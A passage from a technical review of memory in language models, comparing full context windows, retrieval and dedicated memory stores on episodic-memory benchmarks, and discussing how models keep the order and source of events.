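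Huet and colleagues compared putting the whole long book in the context window, retrieving the paragraphs most similar to the question, and fine-tuning the model on the book through OpenAI's service. GPT-4o-mini was the only model they tested in all three ways. The table shows F1 on 548 recall questions, grouped by the number of events that match the cue.

| Model and memory | 0 events | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
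|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole book | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, retrieval | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, whole book | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Retrieval helped the smaller model in every column. The larger model did better with the whole book in context, except on questions that matched six or more events. Retrieval was at a disadvantage because it fetched single paragraphs, and the details of an event were spread over several.

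The fine-tuned model's 0.83 is misleading because Huet and colleagues trained it for 30 passes on the question-answer pairs about single events, so the score mostly reflects memorised answers. The model never recognised that a question had no answer, and it did worse the more events it had to combine. These results are evidence against this simple kind of fine-tuning, but they leave open whether better training methods would work.

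Two other results show how an average can mislead. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.97 on questions with no answer and 0.05 on questions with one matching event. A program that nearly always replied "nothing" would score about the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its score on single events from 0.35 to 0.59 when it used retrieval. But Huet and colleagues note that a known bug affected its answers when it was given the whole book, so part of that gain may have nothing to do with memory.

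Across models, scores were highest when the cue was the content of an event and lowest when it was a date.

### Later scores on the benchmark

Rajesh and colleagues tested the Generative Semantic Workspace on the long book and on a version with 2,000 chapters and over a million tokens. For every system, GPT-4o answered each question using at most 17 chapters, the most needed for any question.

| What GPT-4o received | F1, 200 chapters | F1, 2,000 chapters | Tokens per question, 200 chapters |
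|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 0.629 | not tested | 101,120 |
| LightRAG | 0.678 | 0.494 | 40,476 |
| GraphRAG | 0.714 | 0.544 | 7,340 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.753 | 0.635 | 8,771 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 0.771 | 0.675 | 8,771 |
| Generative Semantic Workspace | 0.850 | 0.773 | 3,587 |

LightRAG, GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 are versions of RAG that link passages through a graph. The comparison is good because it uses one model, sets the same limit on text for every system and includes a full-context baseline for the shorter book. The workspace performed best and also showed the model the least text.

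The workspace's advantage over the whole book comes mainly from questions with long answers. On questions with one matching event, the workspace scored 0.744 and the full book 0.709, a difference close to the margin of error. On questions with six or more matching events, the scores were 0.834 and 0.325. With the whole book in its window, GPT-4o was usually right about the items it listed (precision 0.81) but listed fewer than a quarter of the correct items (recall 0.23). It seems to stop its list too early. Prompting it to work through the book chapter by chapter might close some of the gap, but would cost more.

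The comparison that supports ARTEM, the self-organising network, is weaker. Tan and colleagues report nearly equal recall scores, 0.709 for ARTEM and 0.708 for Google's Gemini 2 Pro with the whole book in its window, but the two figures seem to be different kinds of average. The 0.670 listed for GPT-4o is the plain mean of the five columns in its row of Huet and colleagues' results, whereas ARTEM's 0.709 matches its mean over individual questions. The plain mean of ARTEM's five columns is 0.648, below both GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro. ARTEM's columns include some harder questions about the latest event and about order, so 0.648 may be slightly unfair to it.

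Tan and colleagues also dropped 52 of the 600 questions, 50 of them for exceeding a 512-token limit, and most of these had long answers. But ARTEM used a 14-billion-weight open model to answer, much smaller than its competitors, so matching them counts in its favour. A stronger answering model would probably raise its score.

The models that read the full book in these comparisons all date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may do much better, so the full-context scores of 0.63 to 0.71 are a poor guide to current performance.

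*EMemBench* (2026) tests models with questions about an agent's own experience in text-only games. In a test limited to the first 50 steps of play, GPT-5.1 answered 49.3% correctly with the history in its context window. It scored 49.6% with A-MEM, 48.6% with LangMem and 37.7% with Mem0, three stores that keep notes as text. Qwen2.5-32B, an older and weaker model, rose from 41.0% to 49.9% with LangMem. As with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model gained more from a store.

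GPT-5.1 had similar total scores with its context window and with the separate stores, but each did better on different kinds of questions. It correctly answered 72% of questions about single facts from its window, compared with 52% using Mem0 and 49% using A-MEM. On the questions labelled adversarial, it scored 43% from its window and between 74% and 85% with the stores. If the correct answer to those questions is that the event never happened, a store that finds little has an easy advantage.

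Frontier models from 2026 have also struggled with histories that change over months. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* introduces Memora, a benchmark in which users revise and contradict what they said earlier. Genies tested several frontier models and six memory agents, spot-checked newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and called the results "humbling".

### Conversations

LoCoMo, the most common test of memory for conversations, has 10 long synthetic dialogues and 1,986 questions. Shu and colleagues ran REMem and several competing systems on LoCoMo, on REALTALK, which uses conversations between real people, and on two tests of reasoning about time, Complex-TR and Test of Time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A language model judged the answers on the first three tests, and answers on Test of Time had to match exactly.

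| | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right messages (oracle) | 81.0 | – | – | – |
| Full context | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | – |
| Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 | 78.8 | – |
| Retrieval by similarity (NV-Embed-v2) | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| REMem, better of two versions | 77.5 | 65.3 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

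On the two conversation tests, REMem scores about the same as full context. The margin of error for its LoCoMo score runs from about 76 to 79, which includes the full-context score. Every other store did worse than giving the model the whole conversation. LoCoMo can also measure little improvement from better stores, because the oracle score, which assumes perfect search, is only about four points above full context.

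REMem leads the full-context model on the reasoning tests, by 8 points on Complex-TR and 13 on Test of Time. But REMem's answering model has search tools, while the full-context model only reads and replies, so some of the gain may come from the tools rather than the stored records. TISER, a prompt designed for questions about time, also raised ordinary retrieval from 80.4 to 88.3 on Complex-TR, almost as high as REMem scored without that prompt.

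The E-mem results look more favourable to stores, but their Long-Context baseline never gives the model the whole conversation at once. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, Wang and colleagues report a LoCoMo F1 of 54.2 for E-mem, 45.1 for Mem0, 44.7 for RAG and 37.3 for Long-Context. The Long-Context baseline splits the conversation into windows, answers from each one separately and keeps the most confident answer, so it is likely to do badly on questions that need two distant messages.

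When Wang and colleagues also removed E-mem's helper models and gave the retrieved segments directly to the main model, F1 fell from 54.2 to 38.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several small models read the segments separately, which might help with any long text, whether or not it came from memory.

F1 has a different meaning on LoCoMo, where it measures the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct reply in different words scores poorly. Shu and colleagues' full-context model had an F1 of only 37.8, although the judge marked 76.7% of its answers correct. *CAST* (2026) uses both measures, because word overlap is a poor test of factual accuracy in conversation. Scores from separate papers are also hard to compare. Mem0's F1 on LoCoMo is 25.1 in Shu and colleagues' tests and 45.1 in Wang and colleagues'.

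The evidence from LongMemEval is thinner. CLAM's tests on it included no full-context baseline. Shu and colleagues note that most LongMemEval tasks require only finding the right segment, so the benchmark may test search more than memory of how events relate.

### Tokens, money and histories that outgrow the window

Stores have a clearer advantage in reading cost. In Wang and colleagues' tests, answering a question took 16,910 tokens with the whole LoCoMo conversation, 973 with Mem0 and 643 with RAG. E-mem used 135 tokens of the large model and 2,271 of the small one. If a large-model token costs ten times as much as a small-model one, E-mem's cost per question equals that of about 3,600 small-model tokens, compared with 6,430 for RAG and 169,100 for the whole conversation. The E-mem count probably excludes text that the helpers had already processed and cached, because its best setting in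 a separate test used segments of 8,000 tokens with a budget of about 32,000, far more than 2,271.

LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into a modern context window. In *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, Milosevic (2026) tested much longer simulated discussions between a biomedical researcher and an assistant. The store keeps the last ten messages word for word, along with a profile that a language model updates during the conversation. GPT-4o answered 20 questions at each conversation length.

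| Messages | Full context, % correct | Store, % correct | Tokens shown by the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 85 | 414 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 75 | 3,128 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 70 | 12,162 |
| 7,500 | 50 | 80 | 22,775 |
| 10,000 | 0 (too long) | 85 | 30,096 |
| 15,000 | 0 (too long) | 70 | 45,434 |

With 20 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the individual rows are uncertain, but the overall pattern is plausible. Full-context scores fell well before GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens. The zeros at the bottom come from exceeding that limit, not from poor recall. Milosevic expects models with million-token windows to degrade in the same way at greater lengths, but did not test them because of the cost.

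The store's profile also grew by about three tokens per message. In a separate test on 15 realistic conversations, it retained only about 24% of the facts that a judge asked about. Using a larger model to write the profile did no better, at 23.8%.

Milosevic also compared the store with RAG on six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. RAG answered 60% to 85% of questions about early facts but at most 10% about the current state of the project. The researcher had tightened a significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, and a similarity search ranks both values as equally relevant. The store answered 65% to 90% of questions about the current state but 25% to 40% of those about early facts. These newer models had no full-context baseline, which would have been the most informative comparison.

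Milosevic estimates that a conversation of 1,000 messages costs $8.80 in total with the store and $50 with full context. The estimate uses the standard price for every token the model reads, but a saved key-value cache would avoid recomputing most of the history, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### The argument for a separate episodic memory

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that long-running agents (language models that act over many steps) need a dedicated episodic memory. They want an external store that takes in experience from the context window, returns it when needed and gradually moves what is generally useful into the weights.

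One argument for giving agents episodic memory is that an assistant on a project like Linux, with more than 40 million lines of code and decades of contributions, would have to know what happened, when, why and who was involved. But such a project arguably records most of this already, since its version history shows who changed each line and when, and an agent can search it. The argument is stronger for the agent's own conversations and attempts, which may not be recorded anywhere else.

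Pink and colleagues also require a constant computing cost per token, with no decline in performance over time. Taken strictly, this is too much to require, because a memory of bounded size cannot keep every detail of a growing history. Milosevic's store grew steadily even though it dropped most of the facts. A slowly growing cost is a more reasonable goal, and full-text search may already meet it.

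They define episodic memory for agents by five properties: it lasts, the agent can reason about its contents explicitly, it learns from a single exposure, it stores particular instances, and it keeps their context. They argue that every existing method lacks at least one of these. Retrieval stores text without its context, and fine-tuning needs many examples. But an engineer can combine methods to cover all five properties. Since they wrote, REMem and E-mem have narrowed the gap by keeping much more of an event's context. Both systems are separate stores, so they support the conclusion but weaken the claim that nothing suitable exists.

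The last premise is that agents must consolidate an external store's contents into their weights because the store would grow too expensive without forgetting. But Kfir and Kfir's estimates showed that plain text is cheap to store, and storing it in weights takes space too. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to memorise sequences with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. The minimum number of trainable weights grew in proportion to sequence length. Consolidation saves space only by discarding detail, and the details most likely to be lost are those that make a memory episodic.

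The most serious objection to separate stores is that a long context window already makes them unnecessary. In their own comparison, Pink and colleagues credit methods that extend the window with every property except lasting storage. Test results also support the objection, since REMem, the best store, only equalled full context on the conversation benchmarks LoCoMo and REALTALK, and GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from a store in the game tests. The main evidence against the objection is that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave incomplete lists on the long book.

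Pink and colleagues reply that a window must be large enough for the longest history anyone will need, which nobody knows in advance, and that very large windows either need too much computation or lose details through compression. At 30,000 tokens a day, the rate Kfir and Kfir assume, an assistant would fill Llama 3.1 8B's window in just over four days and a million-token window in 33. Rereading the long book for each question also takes 28 times as many tokens as reading the workspace's notes. The argument is therefore sound for assistants that work for months, but it is not evidence that a store recalls more than a window that can hold the whole history.

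### Is a context window working memory or episodic memory?

In their 2025 paper, Pink and colleagues call the context window working memory, the short-term store people use to hold a phone number while dialling. Like the context window, working memory doesn't keep anything for long, though it has the other four properties on their list.

In 2026, a group that includes several of the same researchers took a different view in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They treat forming the value cache as encoding a memory, and attention to it as retrieval. They note that attention has nearly lossless access to everything in the window, while human recall loses much of what happened.

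This idea is adapted from a 2025 paper by Gershman, Fiete and Irie, who describe human episodic memory as a key-value system. In their account, the brain stores the content of each memory as a value, separate from the key used to find it. According to *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), this means forgetting can be a failure to retrieve a memory that still exists, as when a name is on the tip of one's tongue.

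The two descriptions are compatible, because one concerns how long the window lasts and the other how it works. The key-value account also suggests why a store can help with text that already fits in the window. When GPT-4o listed fewer than a quarter of the matching items, the keys and values for every chapter were still in its cache. The workspace contained no information beyond the book, but it presented the relevant events in 3,587 tokens, where they were easier to find.

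## Whether the order of events is kept

A memory can return all three meeting rooms and still leave open which of them came first. A system can answer that question in three ways:

- **A stored time signal.** The memory keeps some trace of when each item arrived, and the system compares the traces.
- **Inference from the story.** If Ben writes that "they moved it", there must have been an earlier room.
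- **A written date.** The text or record gives a day for each message, and the system compares the days.

A model can infer the order of two events only when one depends on the other. Nothing about the model's guess of room 45, for example, shows whether it came before or after Ana's message. Dates help only if someone writes them down and the system compares them correctly. A time signal would give the order of any two events, but only if the memory keeps it. An order test therefore shows little about whether a memory stores a time signal unless the test removes the dates and rules out inference.

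### Temporal context theory

The best-known psychological account of a stored time signal is the temporal context model, which Marc Howard and Michael Kahana published in 2002. According to *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024), in theories of this kind people bind each memory to a slowly drifting mental context, and recalling the memory brings back its context.

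A toy version shows how drift can encode order. Suppose the context is a list of three numbers. Each new message sets one of them to 1 and halves the others, and each message keeps a copy of the context at that moment:

- Ana's message: (1, 0, 0)
- Ben's message: (0.5, 1, 0)
- the model's guess: (0.25, 0.5, 1)

The cosines between these copies and the latest context are 0.22, 0.49 and 1. Older messages have contexts less similar to the latest one, so the system can put all three in order without dates. EM-ART uses the same halving but keeps a single pattern for a whole episode. Here every message has its own copy, so Monday's copy would remain if Ana repeated herself on Friday.

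In this theory, events that happen close together have similar contexts. This would explain why recalling one event tends to bring back its neighbours, and why people find it harder to order two events that happened close together, which psychologists call the distance effect.

### The Sequence Order Recall Task

Pink and colleagues adapted a recency test from psychology for language models. In their Sequence Order Recall Task (SORT), a model receives two short passages from a text and must identify which appeared first, so guessing scores 50%. The passages' positions in the text determine the correct choice, which means nobody has to write questions or answers. The 2024 dataset has 36,000 pairs of 20- or 50-word passages from nine books that had recently come out of US copyright.

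The models first took the test without being given the books. The best, GPT-4, scored 57%. Their limited success came from pairs of passages that were very close together or very far apart, some of which common sense could put in order. A model can therefore infer little about the order from the passages alone.

They then put an excerpt containing both passages in the context window. Nearly all models scored above 77%, and the best reached 95% with short excerpts. Accuracy fell sharply with longer excerpts, even though these still fitted in the window:

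| Model | Short excerpts | Excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 85% | 65% |

These models date from early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later tests did find the effect of distance again. In excerpts of the same length, accuracy rose with the number of words between the two passages.

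Ordinary retrieval did much worse, with accuracy between 55% and 67%. The software cut the books into passages of about 183 words, fetched the two most similar to the question and put the closest match first. The low accuracy would make sense if the models took the order of the passages as a clue to the order of events, since the closest match is no more likely to be the earlier passage.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the search had found the right passages, and listed these in the order of the book. Llama 3 8B now scored about 90%, well ahead of much larger models. This is encouraging, but it measures reading more than memory, because the software had in effect supplied the answer. It does show that the order lost in similarity search is easy to keep, since a database needs to store only one extra number per passage, its place in the text.

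Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the books made them no more accurate than training that left the books out or included only summaries. The researchers mixed the books with 3,500 unrelated examples of following instructions so that the models would not lose that ability. Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current transformers support semantic memory but not episodic memory.

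That conclusion is a bit strong for two small models and one training method. The training text consisted of 5,000-word chunks, each labelled with the book's title. Only the story itself showed which chunk came earlier, so the models had little chance to learn the order of the whole book. But many of the tested pairs of passages were close enough to fall within one chunk, and the models showed no gain on those either.

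The researchers also tested 155 members of the reading website Goodreads, an average of 7.5 days after they finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They chose correctly 64% of the time with passages of 50 words and 56% with passages of 20. Their accuracy was reliably above chance only when the passages were more than 4,000 words apart, and it peaked at 76% for gaps of more than 25,000 words. These scores aren't comparable with the models' 95%, because the models had a short excerpt in their input while the readers had to remember a whole novel.

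### EM-LLM on a whole novel

In a fairer comparison, Pink and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the whole novel too, all 94,000 tokens of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and asked it about 296 pairs of 50-word passages. They compared its answers with 990 judgements from 97 of the readers. The passages in each pair were between 12 and about 34,000 words apart.

With full attention, the model's accuracy closely followed the readers'. It was near chance for passages close together and rose with distance. The researchers then replaced the attention layers with EM-LLM, which had a local window of 4,096 tokens and could retrieve up to 4,096 more from stored events. Its accuracy was no better than chance, even when it had retrieved the right events.

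In a control experiment with shorter excerpts, most of which fitted in the local window, EM-LLM did about as well as full attention, so it had not simply broken the model. It failed once it had to rely on stored events.

The test used only one model, one book and one threshold for event boundaries, and the researchers did no retraining. A model trained to work with retrieved events might learn to order them. But the comparison changes only the memory, so it is good evidence that EM-LLM, as released, removes an ability that the underlying model has. The novel is famous enough that it may have been in Llama's training data, but knowledge of the plot seems to have contributed little, because both versions had the same weights and the EM-LLM version still guessed.

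### Does the model use the story or a time signal?

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* examines how full attention keeps the order of events. The researchers used the same novel and the same 296 pairs, but removed dates, chapter numbers and similar markers from the text. This left inference from the story and a stored time signal as possible ways to recover the order.

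To separate these, they cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks at random, which leaves each sentence readable but destroys the plot. They made four shuffled versions, with 600 pairs of passages each. Accuracy barely changed for either Llama 3.1 8B or the 70-billion-weight version, though it should have fallen sharply if the models relied on the story. The distance effect also remained. The shuffled texts are very unlikely to have been in the training data, so this experiment addresses the worry about a famous book better than the EM-LLM comparison does.

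The result shows that models can do this task without using the story, though they might use it if a prompt asked them to reason about the plot.

### A single attention head that brings back the time

The researchers next looked for the time signal inside the network. The measure they used, Kendall's τ, compares two orderings:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

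If the true order of the rooms is 12, 30, 45 and a model answers 30, 12, 45, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A perfect order gives 1, and random orders average 0.

Their search had four steps:

1. They gave the model a document of 60,000 random English nouns, which has no story at all, and divided it into passages of 50 words.
2. For each attention head, they averaged the value vectors that the head had stored for each passage. They also averaged the head's output when the same passage appeared again in the question.
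3. They found the direction along which these averages varied most. This gives one number per passage, its position along that direction.
4. They applied the same direction to other texts, a debate in the House of Commons and the shuffled novels, and used τ to check whether the numbers followed the order of the passages.

Many heads stored some information about order, but one head in each model was far better than the rest at both storing and retrieving it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was head 11 in layer 8. When the question quoted a passage, this head put an average of 64% of its attention on the place in the book where the passage first appeared. In the larger model, the corresponding head averaged 39%.

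To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose the stored time reading is 0.2 for passage A and 0.7 for passage B. When the model rereads A in the question, the head takes 64% of its output from A's original tokens and the rest from elsewhere in the book, where the average reading is 0.5. Its output along the time direction is 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.31. For B it is 0.63. Later layers can compare the two outputs to determine that A came first. If the readings had been 0.50 and 0.51, the outputs would differ by less than 0.01, and noise could reverse their order, which would produce the distance effect.

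To test whether the model really uses this signal, the researchers removed it. They took the head's output *o* and the time direction *w*, a vector of length 1, and subtracted the part of the output that lies along *w*:

$$\tilde o=o-(o\cdot w)\,w$$

They did this only while the model was rereading the two passages in the question, so its processing of the novel stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in both models, bringing it close to chance. They repeated the procedure for each of the other heads in the 8B model, and only head 11 in layer 8 was necessary. Making the signal 1.75 times as strong raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%.

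This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from changing one component and measuring the effect on the answers. But a drop of 10% to 15% can reduce accuracy to chance only if average accuracy was already modest. Full attention gives Llama a weak memory for the order of events in a whole book, about as good as the memory of someone who read it last week.

One head also stood out in each of two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, tested on texts of 8,000 tokens. Removing its output lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B also had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. With 25,000 words of text, removing the head cut τ from 0.31 to 0.11. With 500 words, τ fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, so the model seems to have other ways of ordering passages in a short text.

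### Where the time signal comes from

Rotary position encoding is the obvious candidate for the source of the signal, but it changes only queries and keys, not values, so a head can't simply copy a position out of memory.

The researchers switched the encoding off and searched for the signal again, using random token sequences. The stored values carried more information about order than before. The time direction stayed broadly the same, with a cosine of 0.69 to the one from the main experiments. A network with random weights showed little of the signal, with or without the encoding, so the model appears to learn it in training.

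This test covers only what the network stores. The researchers did not run the ordering task without position encoding, because switching it off changes the model's output so much that the answers would mean little. The stored signal does not depend on the encoding, but the model may still need the encoding to use it.

Llama partly matches temporal context theory. In both, retrieving the content of a passage also brings back something about when it occurred. But in Llama, the signal is a single direction that tracks how far into the text a passage lies, measured in tokens rather than time. If Ana and Ben sent their messages two days apart, but the messages are only a few lines apart in a log of 90,000 tokens, the signal is almost the same for both. This is the hardest case for the time signal, and it is common in assistants.

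### Does a missing signal explain EM-LLM's failure?

Neither study reports looking for the time signal inside EM-LLM, so what follows is inference. The two do fit together well, since they used the same model, novel and pairs of passages.

Pink and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the events EM-LLM retrieves contain no information about time, and that full attention may get this information from its global position code. The later experiments support the first claim and weaken the second. EM-LLM does give every retrieved token the same position, but the relevant signal seems to lie in the value vectors, which position encoding doesn't change.

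A more likely explanation is that EM-LLM never forms a usable signal of position when it stores an event. Earlier research suggests that transformers can work out positions without positional encodings. For example, a head could average the vectors of all earlier tokens. If these vectors are independent with variance 1, the average of *n* of them has variance 1/*n*, which is 1/1,000 after 1,000 tokens and 1/90,000 after 90,000. A network could learn to infer position from this variance. In EM-LLM, a head never attends to more than about 8,000 tokens, so the variance stops falling there. A passage 20,000 tokens into the novel would then look the same as one at 80,000.

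The failure could also come from retrieval. Each layer of EM-LLM retrieves its own events, so head 11 can recover a passage's time only if layer 8 retrieves that passage. But the model failed even when it retrieved the relevant events, so poor retrieval is unlikely to be the only cause.

A researcher could decide between these explanations by checking whether the values that EM-LLM stores for each passage follow the order of the book along the time direction. If they do, the order is stored and EM-LLM fails to read it. If they don't, no change to retrieval will help, and designers would have to store the position of each event separately.

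### Memories that sort or compress the past

M+ keeps something like a record of the order of events, because it stores the age of each memory vector and sorts the vectors it retrieves by age. Wang and colleagues describe their test, LongBook Event QA, as a measure of chronological reasoning. GPT-4o extracted 2,638 events involving the main characters of five novels. For each event, the model being tested receives the book and five past events, and has to pick the true event from six options.

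M+ did better on this test than the three alternatives. But GPT-4o invented the five wrong options, so a model can choose correctly by recognising the only event that happened in the book, without knowing when it happened. A proper test of order would have taken its wrong options from elsewhere in the same book. The comparison also favoured M+, because the baseline with the same number of weights saw only 16,000 tokens, and the one with a window of 128,000 tokens was a much smaller model. Neither of the paper's two ablation studies removed the sorting, so its effect on memory for order is unknown.

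Fixed-size memories are even harder to judge. Munkhdalai and colleagues measured Infini-attention by perplexity, passkey retrieval and book summaries, none of which requires a model to identify which of two events came first. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on retrieving hidden items and on BABILong. BABILong comes closer to testing order, because some of its questions ask where a character is after several moves, which depends on the latest move. However, a memory that overwrites old locations with new ones would do well on such questions because it keeps only the latest location, even though it could not identify which came first.

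A time signal in the values might survive Infini-attention's compression in some cases. If a question quotes Ana's message word for word, its keys may be distinctive enough to retrieve mostly her values, along with their time. A question about "the room" matches all three messages, so the memory would blend their times as well as their rooms. Experiments would be needed to test whether this happens in practice.

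*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* lists among its limitations that this kind of time signal may or may not occur in hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent ones. The few attention layers in these models could bring back the time of a passage much as Llama does, provided that they can still attend to the whole text.

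### Written dates in a book with scrambled chapters

The Episodic Memory Benchmark tests dates instead of a time signal. Its invented chapters don't appear in chronological order, and each gives its date once, in the text, so a model that judged order by position would be misled. Huet and colleagues asked some questions about a character's latest state, such as the most recent place where they appeared, and others that required a full list in chronological order, such as every date on which they appeared.

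The table shows results for the 200-chapter book, on questions with at least two matching events. The last column gives τ, computed only for answers that listed every correct item.

| Model and memory | Latest state correct | List complete, in any order | τ of complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book | 36% | 10% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 23% | 10% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole book | 13% | 8% | 0.33 |
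| GPT-4o-mini, retrieval | 36% | 13% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, retrieval | 23% | 18% | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole book | 18% | 3% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 23% | 0% | – |

No model in the study scored above 36% on the latest state or 18% on complete lists. Huet and colleagues conclude that models often put events in the wrong order even when they retrieve the right ones, but the evidence for this is thin. There were 39 questions of each kind, so 18% means seven complete lists, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect τ comes from a single list. The models' most common failure was not finding all the events.

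The questions about the latest state are better evidence, because a model has to find several dates and pick the last. It can fail at either step, and the scores don't show which. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

Huet and colleagues also put the chapters of a shorter, 20-chapter book in date order, which might have helped because position and date would then agree. On ordinary recall questions with two matching events, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.93 to 0.96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.73 to 0.84. Over all questions, though, the improvement was not statistically significant for any of the four models. These were not questions about order, so the results don't show how much sorting the chapters would help with chronology.

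### Letting software sort the dates

Shu and colleagues report the strongest results on written dates, with REMem. Test of Time gives a model hundreds of facts about people and organisations with anonymous labels, each with its dates, and asks eight types of question. Three of these depend directly on order. The table shows the percentage of exact answers, with 350 questions of each type:

| Method | Before or after | First or last | Timeline |
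|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 81.1 | 46.3 |
| Full context, GPT-5-chat | 80.0 | 84.9 | 58.0 |
| Retrieval by similarity (NV-Embed-v2) | 43.1 | 74.6 | 26.6 |
| Retrieval by keyword (BM25) | 71.1 | 92.3 | 79.1 |
| REMem, single search | 74.6 | 90.9 | 20.9 |
| REMem, repeated searches with tools | 97.4 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

Every row except the second uses GPT-4.1-mini to answer, so a small model with REMem's tools scores higher than a larger one that reads everything. With GPT-5-chat as the answering model, REMem averaged 99.0 across all eight types.

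The systems in the last two rows use the same kind of stored records, yet their timeline scores differ by 72 points, so having the dates was evidently not enough. The single search returns the ten best-matching sentences and ten facts, which may not include all the events that belong on the timeline. The version with tools can search again and have software sort the results by date, which is trivial for a program but error-prone for a language model.

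The test favors this approach because every fact comes with correct dates and the labels make clear who is who. An assistant first has to extract the dates from ordinary conversation. One LoCoMo question was which pet a woman named Jolene had adopted more recently, Susie or Seraphim. Ordinary retrieval found an earlier mention and answered Susie, while REMem compared the dates and correctly answered Seraphim. But on another question, about how many months had passed between a man's two adoptions, REMem answered one and ordinary retrieval correctly answered three.

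Models can also misread the question even when they have the dates. Shu and colleagues examined 100 of REMem's errors on Complex-TR, a set of questions about people's careers and similar histories. In 42, the system found the right people or organisations but matched them to the wrong period. In about 18, it went in the wrong direction, for example by confusing "before" with "after", or skipped to a later event.

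Unlike a time signal, dates also can't show the order of events within a single day. If Ana and Ben had both written on 4 March, a store that records only the day would not show which message came first. Numbering the messages in sequence would fix this with almost no overhead.

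## Whether the source of information is kept

A store can keep the order of the meeting-room messages by numbering them, and their source by writing the sender's name beside each one. This works while the store holds the original messages, but keeping the source often fails once a language model condenses them into notes or has to work out from memory who said what.

### Source monitoring and reality monitoring

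In 1993 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay described how people work out where their memories came from, a process they called source monitoring. According to *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), their theory is still the dominant one. It holds that people judge a memory's source from its qualities, such as perceptual detail, time and place, emotion, and any trace of the mental work that produced it. For example, someone who heard Ben announce room 30 may remember his voice and the corridor, while someone who worked out the room from a calendar remembers more of the reasoning and less of the scene.

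Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they thought or imagined. People confuse the two kinds of memory when they are alike. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material the experimenter supplied, and later misattributed much of the material.

All of a language model's sources are alike in this way, because they all reach it as tokens. The model does have one advantage over people, since chat software inserts a marker at the start of each speaker's turn. For an assistant, the source problem divides into three questions:

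- **Which speaker or document said this?** Ana said room 12 and Ben said room 30.
- **Did the model itself produce it?** Room 45 was the model's own guess.
- **Did an answer come from the context window or from the weights?** If the assistant tells a colleague that visitors to Japan need a visa, it may have read this in a travel policy that someone pasted in, or it may have learned it in training.

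A transcript labeled with speakers' names records who said what, including which words were the model's own. It can't show whether the model drew an answer from its context or its weights, because the text looks the same either way.

### Telling the model's own words from a user's

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test from research on people to six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up a second. It then had to say whether it had made up the second word or been given it.

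When this question came straight after the pair, every model identified its own words every time. This was easy, since the model only had to check whether the text just above contained a second word. Scores on supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, got 94% or 100% right, depending on the format, but the smallest Gemma model got only 48% in one format. Some errors occurred because the smaller models had sometimes written down a different word from the one they received.

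In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In some runs, they also received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. The last column below is the average of the other two, and guessing would score 50%.

| | Supplied words | Model's own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
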